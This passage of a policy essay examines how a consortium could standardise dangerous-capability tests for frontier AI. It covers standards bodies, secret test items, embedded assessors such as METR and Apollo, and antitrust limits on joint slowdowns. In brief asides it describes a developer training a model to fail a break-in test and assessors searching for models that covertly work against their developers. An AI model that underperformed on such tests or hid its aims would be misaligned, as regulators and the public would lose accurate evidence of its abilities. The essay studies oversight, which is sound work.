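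The first results covered models from most of the large American developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were rated "good". MLCommons added French in February 2025 and published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks that October. Competitors evidently accept an outside body that keeps its test items secret and grades their products by name.

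AILuminate mainly tests whether a model gives harmful answers to ordinary users. A model could refuse every request for help with an attack and earn an excellent grade, yet still be able to carry out the attack. The break-in test measures that ability, which developers have more reason to keep private.

### SC 42 and JTC 21

Formal standards committees have the recognition that these consortia lack. ISO and IEC created one such committee, SC 42, in 2017, and its member national bodies nominate the experts who write its texts. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Fort counted 39 participating members. If all of them and no other members voted, ten votes against would block a draft, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

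In December 2023 the committee produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Companies can be certified to it, as Anthropic was in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a process for assessing risks, not what its models can do.

Europe's equivalent is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. It has the strongest route into law of any body here because it drafts harmonised standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, by April 2025. The committee missed the deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when one on quality management did. That month CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the work, including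 small drafting groups and permission to skip the final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the standards were late.

The standards' legal force probably contributed to the delay, since a careless sentence in a harmonised standard can cost companies money across Europe. The delay also shows the risk of legislators setting a deadline before experts have a text. The request to JTC 21 did not cover the most capable general-purpose models, for which the EU relies on its code of practice, so even standards delivered on time would not have specified the break-in test.

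### How the bodies compare

| Body | Recognised partners | Members write the text | Rule for overcoming a minority | Stated intellectual-property policy | Route into standards or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation | No | Yes | Probably a three-quarters vote | Free specifications; patent terms unclear | Yes, through JTC 1, but unused |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes, as guidance | None made public | Confidentiality for shared information; no public patent policy | No direct route |
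| MLCommons (AILuminate) | No | Yes | Working groups seek consensus | Contributor agreements and an open licence for sample prompts | No direct route |
| SC 42 | Yes | Partly, through national experts | Two-thirds in favour, at most a quarter against | Yes, shared by ISO, IEC and the ITU | Yes |
| JTC 21 | Yes, within Europe | Partly, through national experts | Weighted national vote | Yes | Yes, the AI Act |

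No body has all five features. SC 42 comes closest on paper, but the people who test frontier models write little of its text. Appia has some of those people and a path to SC 42's parent committee, so it could become a 3GPP-style consortium without a new treaty or institution. Most of all, it would need Chinese members or partners. It would also need a patent policy that covers every working group.

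### Drafting without an obligation to comply

The six large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already work together on safety documents in the Forum, so the absence of Amazon, Anthropic and Meta from Appia hardly means that they refuse to work with rivals. They may doubt that Appia will address frontier risks, or be waiting to see its first specifications. They may also lack the staff to join another standards effort. OpenAI alone lists eight besides Appia in which it takes part.

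The Agentic AI Foundation, a sister organisation of Appia, has grown much faster. The Linux Foundation, which hosts both, launched it in December 2025 to develop common ways for AI agents to connect to data, tools and one another. These are mostly compatibility standards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October. Two are large Chinese companies. Ant Group joined that autumn, and Alibaba had joined by August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Appia began with 13 members, none of them Chinese.

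This is what one would expect given the difference between compatibility and safety standards, but the comparison is rough because the Agentic AI Foundation is six months older and started with software that many developers already used. Joining is also weak evidence of effort, as the 300 silent members of 3GPP show. Still, Alibaba's membership makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers will not join an American-hosted consortium. It is unclear whether they would join one that tests their models for dangerous abilities, since nobody seems to have tried this.

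There is no public example of frontier developers settling a serious disagreement over a safety text. 3GPP's records show which companies supported which channel code and the result of the vote on a disputed limit. The Forum publishes only finished briefs, so outsiders cannot see what its members disagreed about or left out. The briefs may reflect difficult compromises or only describe what all six companies already did.

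Membership has placed few demands on laboratories so far. Under the contract C2PA uses, no member has to market a product based on the project, and members can leave at any time by giving notice. A poor AILuminate grade does not stop a release, and the Forum's biosafety threshold carries no penalty. A laboratory might support a strict threshold in a voluntary text but oppose the same wording once a regulator could enforce it.

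Legal force could also lead companies to join, for the same reason that silence in 5G meetings hurt American firms. If the European Commission accepted an Appia test as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon would have to work with a text written partly by their competitors, and joining would become the easiest way to change it.

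## What laboratories and states need to keep secret

A company that joins 3GPP to influence its specifications has to argue in public, because anyone can download the specifications and the members' contributions from 3GPP's website for free. Meetings are less open. Under 3GPP's procedures, a company that qualifies for membership can attend as a guest for a limited period, but may only listen and receive documents.

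This openness reveals little that members need to keep secret. The specifications define the signals a phone must send, but not the chip designs, which each manufacturer keeps to itself. They also define how a SIM card uses a secret key to prove its identity, while each operator keeps its own subscribers' keys. An AI consortium would need to keep more secret, including parts of the tests.

### Four kinds of secret

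Held-out test items lose their value once a developer can train its model on them. In a test for a dangerous ability, the developer may want the model to fail. Suppose a model breaches 30 of the 50 networks in the break-in test. If the developer knew those networks, it could train the model to fail on them. The score might fall to 5, while the model remained just as dangerous to other networks. Testers need the items, but the people drafting the protocol only have to specify how many there are, how hard they should be, how testers select them and when to replace them.

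Test items can also leak during a test, because a tester who sends them to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer a copy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company offered some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it did not store what they sent. A protocol could require this.

Information that would help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not a model has trained on it. A biology test needs some of this information because the marker has to know whether the model's advice would work. The protocol doesn't need to include it. For example, the protocol could require questions about laboratory problems that specialists find hard to solve from published sources, without naming the problems.

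Commercial secrets are mostly irrelevant to a test of a finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company cannot publish, and a tester can count breached networks without knowing either. But some proposed measures concern the laboratory itself. Kaplan, for example, suggests tracking how much a model speeds up AI research, and a protocol for that would require information that every laboratory hides from its rivals.

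States also hold classified knowledge about weapons, attack software and weaknesses in infrastructure. They can sometimes use this knowledge to contribute to a test without revealing it. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, helped Anthropic build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used the list to write test conversations. A shared protocol could similarly include a place in the report for the result of a government's own test. But the Chinese and American partners could not check each other's classified results, so a common threshold should not depend on them.

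### The secret cipher GEA-1

Mobile standards have included secret specifications before. In the late 1990s, security experts at ETSI designed a cipher called GEA-1 to protect data sent over GPRS, an extension of GSM that gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s. They later added a second cipher, GEA-2. ETSI released the designs only to companies that agreed to keep them confidential, so independent cryptographers could not examine them.

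*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, by Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), contains the first public attacks on both algorithms. They had obtained the designs from an anonymous source.

GEA-1 encrypts data by combining it with a keystream, a long sequence of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The key has 64 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible keys. The cipher calculates a 64-bit value from the key and uses it to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. It then generates the keystream from these registers, which change at every step. Because of the way GEA-1 fills them, the 31-bit and 33-bit registers can start with only 2⁴⁰ combinations of values, although they hold 64 bits between them and one would expect close to 2⁶⁴.

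An attacker can therefore split the problem:

1. Guess a predictable part of a message and compare it with the encrypted version, which reveals a piece of the keystream. The attack needs as little as 65 bits.
2. List all 2³² possible starting states of the 32-bit register in a table, along with the bits that each would produce.
3. Go through the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations for the other two registers, and look up whether any entry in the table would complete the observed keystream.

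The attack takes about as much work as running the GEA-1 cipher 2⁴⁰ times, so the cipher's effective strength was 40 bits. The attack also needs 44.5 GiB of memory. A computer that ran the cipher a billion times a second would finish the attack in about 18 minutes, compared with 585 years to try every 64-bit key.

Beierle and colleagues concluded that the designers had deliberately limited the encryption's strength to 40 bits, because the interaction between the registers was "highly unlikely to occur by chance". Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* compares the odds to those of winning the German lottery twice in a row, about one in 200 trillion.

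Export law was the likely motive for weakening GEA-1. In its 1998 design requirements, ETSI asked for an algorithm that companies could generally export under the restrictions of the time. Many governments controlled strong encryption as a military technology, and 40 bits was a common limit for freely exported products. After the attack became public, ETSI confirmed to journalists that export rules had limited GEA-1's strength.

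The export requirement had a legitimate purpose, since a cipher that nobody could export would have been useless in a worldwide system. Combining it with secrecy caused the harm. People who knew that GEA-1 had a 64-bit key had no way of learning that it gave only 40 bits of protection. Manufacturers who had signed the confidentiality terms could read the design, but they either missed the weakness or kept quiet about it. Secrecy also hid an apparently honest mistake in GEA-2. The researchers found no deliberate flaw in that cipher, yet they could break it with about 2⁴⁵ evaluations, given 1,600 bytes of keystream.

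The flaw also remained in phones after the export rules had ended. Manufacturers should have dropped GEA-1 from new phones by 2013, but the researchers still found it in recent models. They then contacted ETSI, which decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum.

3GPP now publishes its main ciphers. 4G and 5G networks can use AES (the US government's standard), SNOW 3G (designed in Sweden), or ZUC (designed in China). ETSI's experts opened ZUC to public evaluation in 2010, before 3GPP adopted it. Outside cryptographers found a flaw in how the cipher started up, which its designers corrected. American and Chinese companies can accept each other's ciphers in one specification because both can look for weaknesses in them.

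An AI consortium should be wary of any requirement that a state asks it to keep confidential. Suppose a government wanted the break-in test to exclude a type of network that its own agencies attack. If the exclusion were a regional option, like those in 3GPP's specifications, other countries could at least see it and decline to copy it. If it were part of a secret text shared by all countries, every country's test would have the same gap and few people would know about it.

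### A biological-risk test with secret questions

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, because a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. The equivalent for AI would be to publish the test method and reporting format but keep the test items secret. A trusted body would store the items, and assessors who had passed background checks and signed confidentiality agreements would run them.

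Biology is a hard case for this arrangement because both the questions and a good model's answers may be dangerous. OpenAI describes two ways of testing for biological risk. One is a fixed set of questions, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. In the other, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of its model that answers any request, even harmful ones, and to score how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. A protocol could combine the two methods and divide the information as follows.

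| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Model version, number of questions and attempts, scoring rules, human scores for comparison, results with safeguards on and off | Everyone |
| Questions, correct answers and the specialists' scenarios | The trusted body and cleared assessors |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | Cleared assessors and a few of the developer's staff |
| Training data and methods | The developer |

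A reader could then learn that a model answered 45 of 100 questions correctly with its safeguards off and 2 with them on, compared with 22 for human specialists. These scores would give a regulator a good deal of information without revealing how to grow a virus.

The supply of questions would be a problem. Suppose the trusted body has 300 questions and draws 100 at random for each test. A developer that secretly recorded them would have seen about 87% of the collection after five tests (1 − (2/3)⁵). The body could use each question only once, but testing six laboratories that each released five models a year would then require 3,000 new questions annually. At $1,000 each, they would cost $3 million, as much as the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for the 2025 financial year. The laboratories could easily afford this, but finding enough virologists to write the questions would be harder.

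Secret answers may also be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked chemistry and biology questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an AI benchmark, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The benchmark's own team estimated about 18%. Outsiders could check the answers because the questions were public. For secret questions, the trusted body would need biologists with security clearance from different institutions to answer each question independently, and it should publish how often they disagreed.

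A laboratory would also object to delaying a release over questions it had never seen. After the test, its own cleared biologist could inspect the questions and challenge any faulty ones. Testers could not safely reuse the inspected questions, so every appeal would increase the demand for new ones.

The specialists' scenarios fit the arrangement less well because their scores are personal judgements, and a second panel could score the same model differently under the same rules. A protocol could include these scores as supporting evidence, but they are a poor basis for a threshold.

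### Assessors inside the laboratories

Rival laboratories have already trusted one outside organisation with some of their secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies redacted nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions the report notes. The Forum's members also share confidential information with one another, under an agreement that restricts its use to safety and security.

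Anthropic then went further, announcing on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and whether any findings depend significantly on the removed material.

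These terms are better than the earlier ones, which let Anthropic veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or remove any passage from it. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, which relied only on an internal company report. But once METR had wider access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic explained that it did not want its confidential information to help competitors move faster.

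METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that it was plausible they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a three-month delay had depended on whether the models had crossed the threshold, competitors and regulators would have had to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

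Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. This is a serious objection to using embedded assessors instead of a protocol, but it suggests why assessors need one. A protocol could list the results that a developer may never redact, such as the score, the number of attempts and the effort spent on drawing out the model's abilities, so that the developer and the assessor would only have to argue about other redactions.

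OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

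Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

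Transluce's terms improve on OpenAI's 2025 terms, which required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. But Transluce still may not publish results about internal-only models, and that restriction would make a common protocol unworkable. A developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and a rival could not check whether that developer had complied with the threshold. The consortium's members would have to agree in advance to publish at least the required scores for such models.

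Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Limited access hardly matters for some questions, since a tester can run the break-in test without reading a company's internal messages. But assessors need much wider access to find out whether a laboratory has hidden a model or made only a weak effort to draw out a model's abilities.

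The terms of access are a promising subject for a specification. Anthropic observes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so a consortium would have a text to start from. It could write rules on access without handling any dangerous test items.

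### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

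The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its engineers may now wonder which answers to an assessor could get them fired. This matters because an assessor with access to thousands of files needs someone to point out the important ones.

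OpenAI's new arrangements include rules on conversations with employees. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish information from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms prevent an employee's careless remark from appearing in a report as fact, but they do not by themselves protect the employee. A specification could list the subjects that employees may discuss with an accredited assessor without asking permission, and developers could write that list into employment contracts. Companies would also benefit, because they could still discipline anyone who revealed a secret outside the list.

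### Who would hold the test items

A body that held everybody's test items would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. METR (2026) reports two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR is a small non-profit, and a foreign intelligence service would be a much more capable opponent.

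Among allied countries, an AI safety institute could probably serve as the cleared assessor. The United States and China have no shared standard for who counts as cleared, because neither government would accept the other's background checks. American export controls might also prevent a Chinese assessor from reading detailed questions about pathogens.

An international body would not automatically be trusted either. In the 1990s a UN commission inspected Iraq for banned weapons. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission to spy on the Iraqi government, and the UN replaced it later that year. China would surely remember this if an international institute with American staff asked to test an unreleased Chinese model.

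Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. The body could publish a digital fingerprint of the test items in advance. If it later replaced a question to favour one developer, the fingerprint would no longer match. Seven partners could also encrypt the items and divide the key so that any five of them, but no fewer, could unlock the items. However, somebody has to decrypt the items to run the test, and whoever controls the computer used for this can copy them.

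Each partner could instead write and keep its own test items and run them on every released model. This would expose some cheating. If a Chinese model breached 60% of the networks in the American and European sets but only 30% in the Chinese one, while foreign models did equally well on all three, the results would suggest that the Chinese partner had cheated. With 50 networks in each set, though, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so careful cheating would go unnoticed. The partners would also be unable to test unreleased models, because no laboratory is likely to give a rival state's testers access to them.

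For ordinary hacking puzzles, a neutral host such as Singapore might be acceptable to both the United States and China, since a leak would do little harm beyond the need to write new puzzles. A leak of biology questions could be permanent and deadly, so the two governments would probably keep their own questions and share only the method and the reporting format. Unless they let somebody read both sets, they could not tell whether a score of 40% on the American questions indicated more danger than 25% on the Chinese ones.

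## Antitrust law and agreements among competing laboratories

Even if laboratories could trust one another with secrets, competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) would limit what they may agree on. It forbids competitors to agree on matters each should decide alone, such as prices, output or release dates. A price cartel is a prisoner's dilemma, like an agreement to do costly safety work. Competition law is meant to make cartels break down because customers then benefit. A court could treat a joint promise to test every model for three months before release the same way, even though the promise protects people outside the market.

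US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, so a plaintiff does not have to show that they harmed competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the loss. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that a three-month delay agreed among the laboratories made those months worth 10% less. The subscribers' loss would be $60 million, and the laboratories would owe $180 million.

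### Safety standards that exclude competitors

Companies have used safety standards against rivals before. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice-chair of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped prepare a question to the society about such delays. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable because its volunteer officials had acted with its apparent authority. An AI consortium would run the same risk if an employee of one laboratory could rule that a rival's test result did not conform.

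Courts are more lenient toward a standards body if anyone affected can take part, members can object and appeal, and the text goes no further than the technical problem requires. A group can still break antitrust law while following the body's rules. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in buildings. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies claimed the legal protection for lobbying a government, because many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1988. Laboratories that packed a meeting to weaken an AI test could not defend themselves by arguing that a regulator would later adopt the test.

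### American and European protections

The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body's standards work under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, if the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time. To qualify for either protection, a body must write voluntary consensus standards through an open process with a balance of interests, due process and appeals. The Act does not cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

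The Act's definition of a standards body excludes the companies that take part in the body. In the subscription example, a qualifying consortium that had given notice would owe at most $60 million, but its member laboratories could still owe $180 million. A consortium of only six laboratories would probably not qualify, because it would lack a balance of interests.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, give companies more reassurance. A standardisation agreement normally raises no concern if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can obtain access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A common test method could easily meet all four conditions, but a binding promise to delay a release could not, because compliance would be mandatory. An agreement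 that fails one of the conditions may still be lawful, but the Commission would have to examine its effects.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their shared design for the filler neck. The case suggests that a common AI threshold should be a minimum, and that no laboratory should promise its rivals not to exceed it.

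### TruePosition against 3GPP

3GPP has faced an antitrust suit. TruePosition, an American company, made equipment that located 911 callers' phones by comparing when their signals reached receivers at several towers. According to EE World's *Cell phone standards and antitrust behavior*, AT&T and T-Mobile used the technology at more than 90,000 towers. In a competing method, OTDOA, the phone measures signals from the towers. 3GPP added OTDOA to its 4G specifications before TruePosition's method.

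TruePosition sued Ericsson, Qualcomm, Alcatel-Lucent, ETSI and 3GPP in Pennsylvania in July 2011. In a statement carried by Business Wire, the company said the three manufacturers had abused their authority in the standards committees to favour OTDOA, a positioning method in which they had economic interests. It also said nobody had deployed OTDOA successfully. Courthouse News adds that the manufacturers' employees had allegedly got round deadlines.

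In January 2012 Judge Robert Kelly found that TruePosition had not shown that the companies conspired rather than acted independently, since three companies may support the same technology simply because each expects to profit from it. He let TruePosition amend its complaint against the manufacturers and gather limited evidence on whether an American court had jurisdiction over ETSI. That August he allowed the amended claims against the manufacturers to proceed because the allegations, read together, now gave rise to "more than speculation" (quoted in Cablefax, 2012). He did not have to find them probable. *Alcatel, Others Can't Duck TruePosition's 4G Collusion Claims* (Sarfo, 2012) reports that in October he refused another attempt to end the suit.

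3GPP is not a legal entity, but TruePosition still sued it, and 3GPP hired lawyers and brought counterclaims. In July 2014, the court granted a joint motion by TruePosition and 3GPP to end 3GPP's part in the case. The order, *TruePosition, Inc. vs. LM Ericsson Telephone Company* (2014), dismissed 3GPP "with prejudice and without costs", so TruePosition could not bring the same claims against it again. In ruling on the motions to dismiss, the court found only that the allegations were plausible, but the defendants still spent years in litigation.

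3GPP's procedures now contain several safeguards against such a suit. The February 2025 version requires 3GPP's partners to hold training on competition law at least once a year for elected leaders and relevant support staff. Candidates for chair or vice-chair need a letter from their employer confirming that they have taken the training or will do so. Every meeting starts with a reminder to obey competition law and a promise that the group's leaders will act impartially. Members are also reminded to submit new work items in good time so that everyone can consider them fairly, which addresses a problem close to the one TruePosition complained about. The procedures also provide a right to have an objection to a biased chair recorded, and a right to appeal.

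An AI consortium could easily copy all of this. Doing so would address the danger that companies will use a committee to shut out a competitor, as they allegedly did in the Hydrolevel and TruePosition cases. It would do much less about an agreement that all the competitors willingly join and that harms their customers.

### Four kinds of AI agreement

The risk depends mainly on how much of a laboratory's own business the agreement decides.

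| Agreement | Example from the break-in test | Main danger to competition | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test method | Ten attempts on each of 50 networks | The method favours its authors' models | Low |
| Common reporting | Each laboratory publishes its score and settings | Rivals learn about one another's plans | Low after release, higher before |
| Common threshold | Stronger safeguards are due at 20 networks | Laboratories stop competing on safety or shut out small rivals | Moderate, higher if binding |
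| Joint delay or limit | All laboratories wait three months | Customers get better models later | High |

A common test method can increase competition by making models easier for customers to compare. It can also reduce competition if only rich companies can afford it or if it makes a rival's model look worse than it is. Open meetings and appeals address both risks.

Reports on released models also help customers, but reports on unreleased ones could help competitors coordinate. If a laboratory learns that its closest rival's next model has breached 22 networks and faces a three-month delay, it knows it can postpone its own release or raise its prices. Developers could avoid this by giving early results to an independent assessor and publishing them when the model comes out. The Frontier Model Forum says its arrangement for sharing information about threats and capabilities of concern ensures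 antitrust compliance, but no court appears to have examined it.

A shared threshold on a safety test carries little antitrust risk if each laboratory decides for itself how to respond to the results. The risk grows if members agree on a response, and grows further if they punish outsiders. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell the computing power that smaller developers need. If they agreed to refuse it to any developer whose model failed the test, a court might call this a boycott.

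An agreement among laboratories to delay releases carries the most antitrust risk because it directly restricts what customers can buy. Safety may be a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Laboratories that said competition forced them to skimp on testing would be making almost the same argument.

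Laboratories that agree to delay a release would do better to argue that the delay improves the product. If the extra work stops a model from deleting its users' files, the users benefit, and a court can weigh that benefit under the rule of reason. Tests for dangerous abilities mainly protect people who don't use the model, and a court would find that benefit harder to count.

The antitrust risk also depends on the form of the response. A fixed three-month wait removes any advantage from working faster. Allowing a model to go on sale once its safeguards have survived a specified attack restricts competition less, because the best safety team can release first, and it probably protects people better. OpenAI's November proposal for agreed limits on capability would carry as much antitrust risk as a joint delay unless a government imposed the limits.

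### The subscribers' suit

Customers have already sued over the riskiest kind of agreement, a joint slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

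The plaintiffs object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone and called for government support for a global effort.

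The suit faces the problem that defeated TruePosition's first complaint. Four executives who publicly support the same idea may each be speaking independently, and supporting a slowdown is not the same as promising one. But public statements can still lead to an antitrust case. In 2006 the FTC brought one against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to set out the terms on which it would end a price war. According to an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A plaintiff could describe this as an invitation to coordinate, although Anthropic presented it as a response to the danger of AI that improves itself.

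Amodei's essay anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Both could be right, because they may have been discussing different activities. OpenAI can publish its test results or agree on a scoring rule today with little antitrust risk, but even a waiver for conversations might not protect a joint delay that resulted from them.

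### Exemption or guidance

Supporters of an exemption worry most about cooperation that never starts. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that companies narrow or abandon plans because the law is uncertain, so the harm does not appear in court records. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models, a limit that an earlier analysis had linked to antitrust concerns. The exercise is weak evidence because laboratories have plenty of commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals. Four laboratories have since let METR examine unreleased models, which suggests that an independent tester can solve part of the problem.

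Private lawsuits are a better argument for legislation. Even if the FTC and the Justice Department say they will not challenge a plan, customers or competitors can still sue, as TruePosition and the AI subscribers did. Official answers can also take months, as Schnabel and Crane (2026) note in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, and a later administration can reverse them. The Justice Department approved IEEE's new patent policy in a 2015 letter, then largely rejected the letter's reasoning in 2020.

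Two models are before Congress. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June 2026, would exempt both sharing information about AI security risks and coordinating delays to reduce them. A Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, is more cautious. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office, it would give companies an "affirmative defense" if they cooperate in good faith and only to address a covered risk. Companies would have to prove that they met the defence's conditions. According to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill covers limited delays, requires written notice to the Justice Department, and lets courts stop conduct that harms competition or makes AI less secure. The notice would give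 officials a chance to spot a cartel, but companies might still spend years in court before they won.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that the largest companies want protection from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that seek regulation and an exemption together, because regulation could keep out new competitors (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of concentrated corporate power agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

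The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most who answered in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One thought that a standards body could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all. The panel was small and invited, and its answers were anonymous, but they make it hard to claim that specialists see an obvious need for an exemption.

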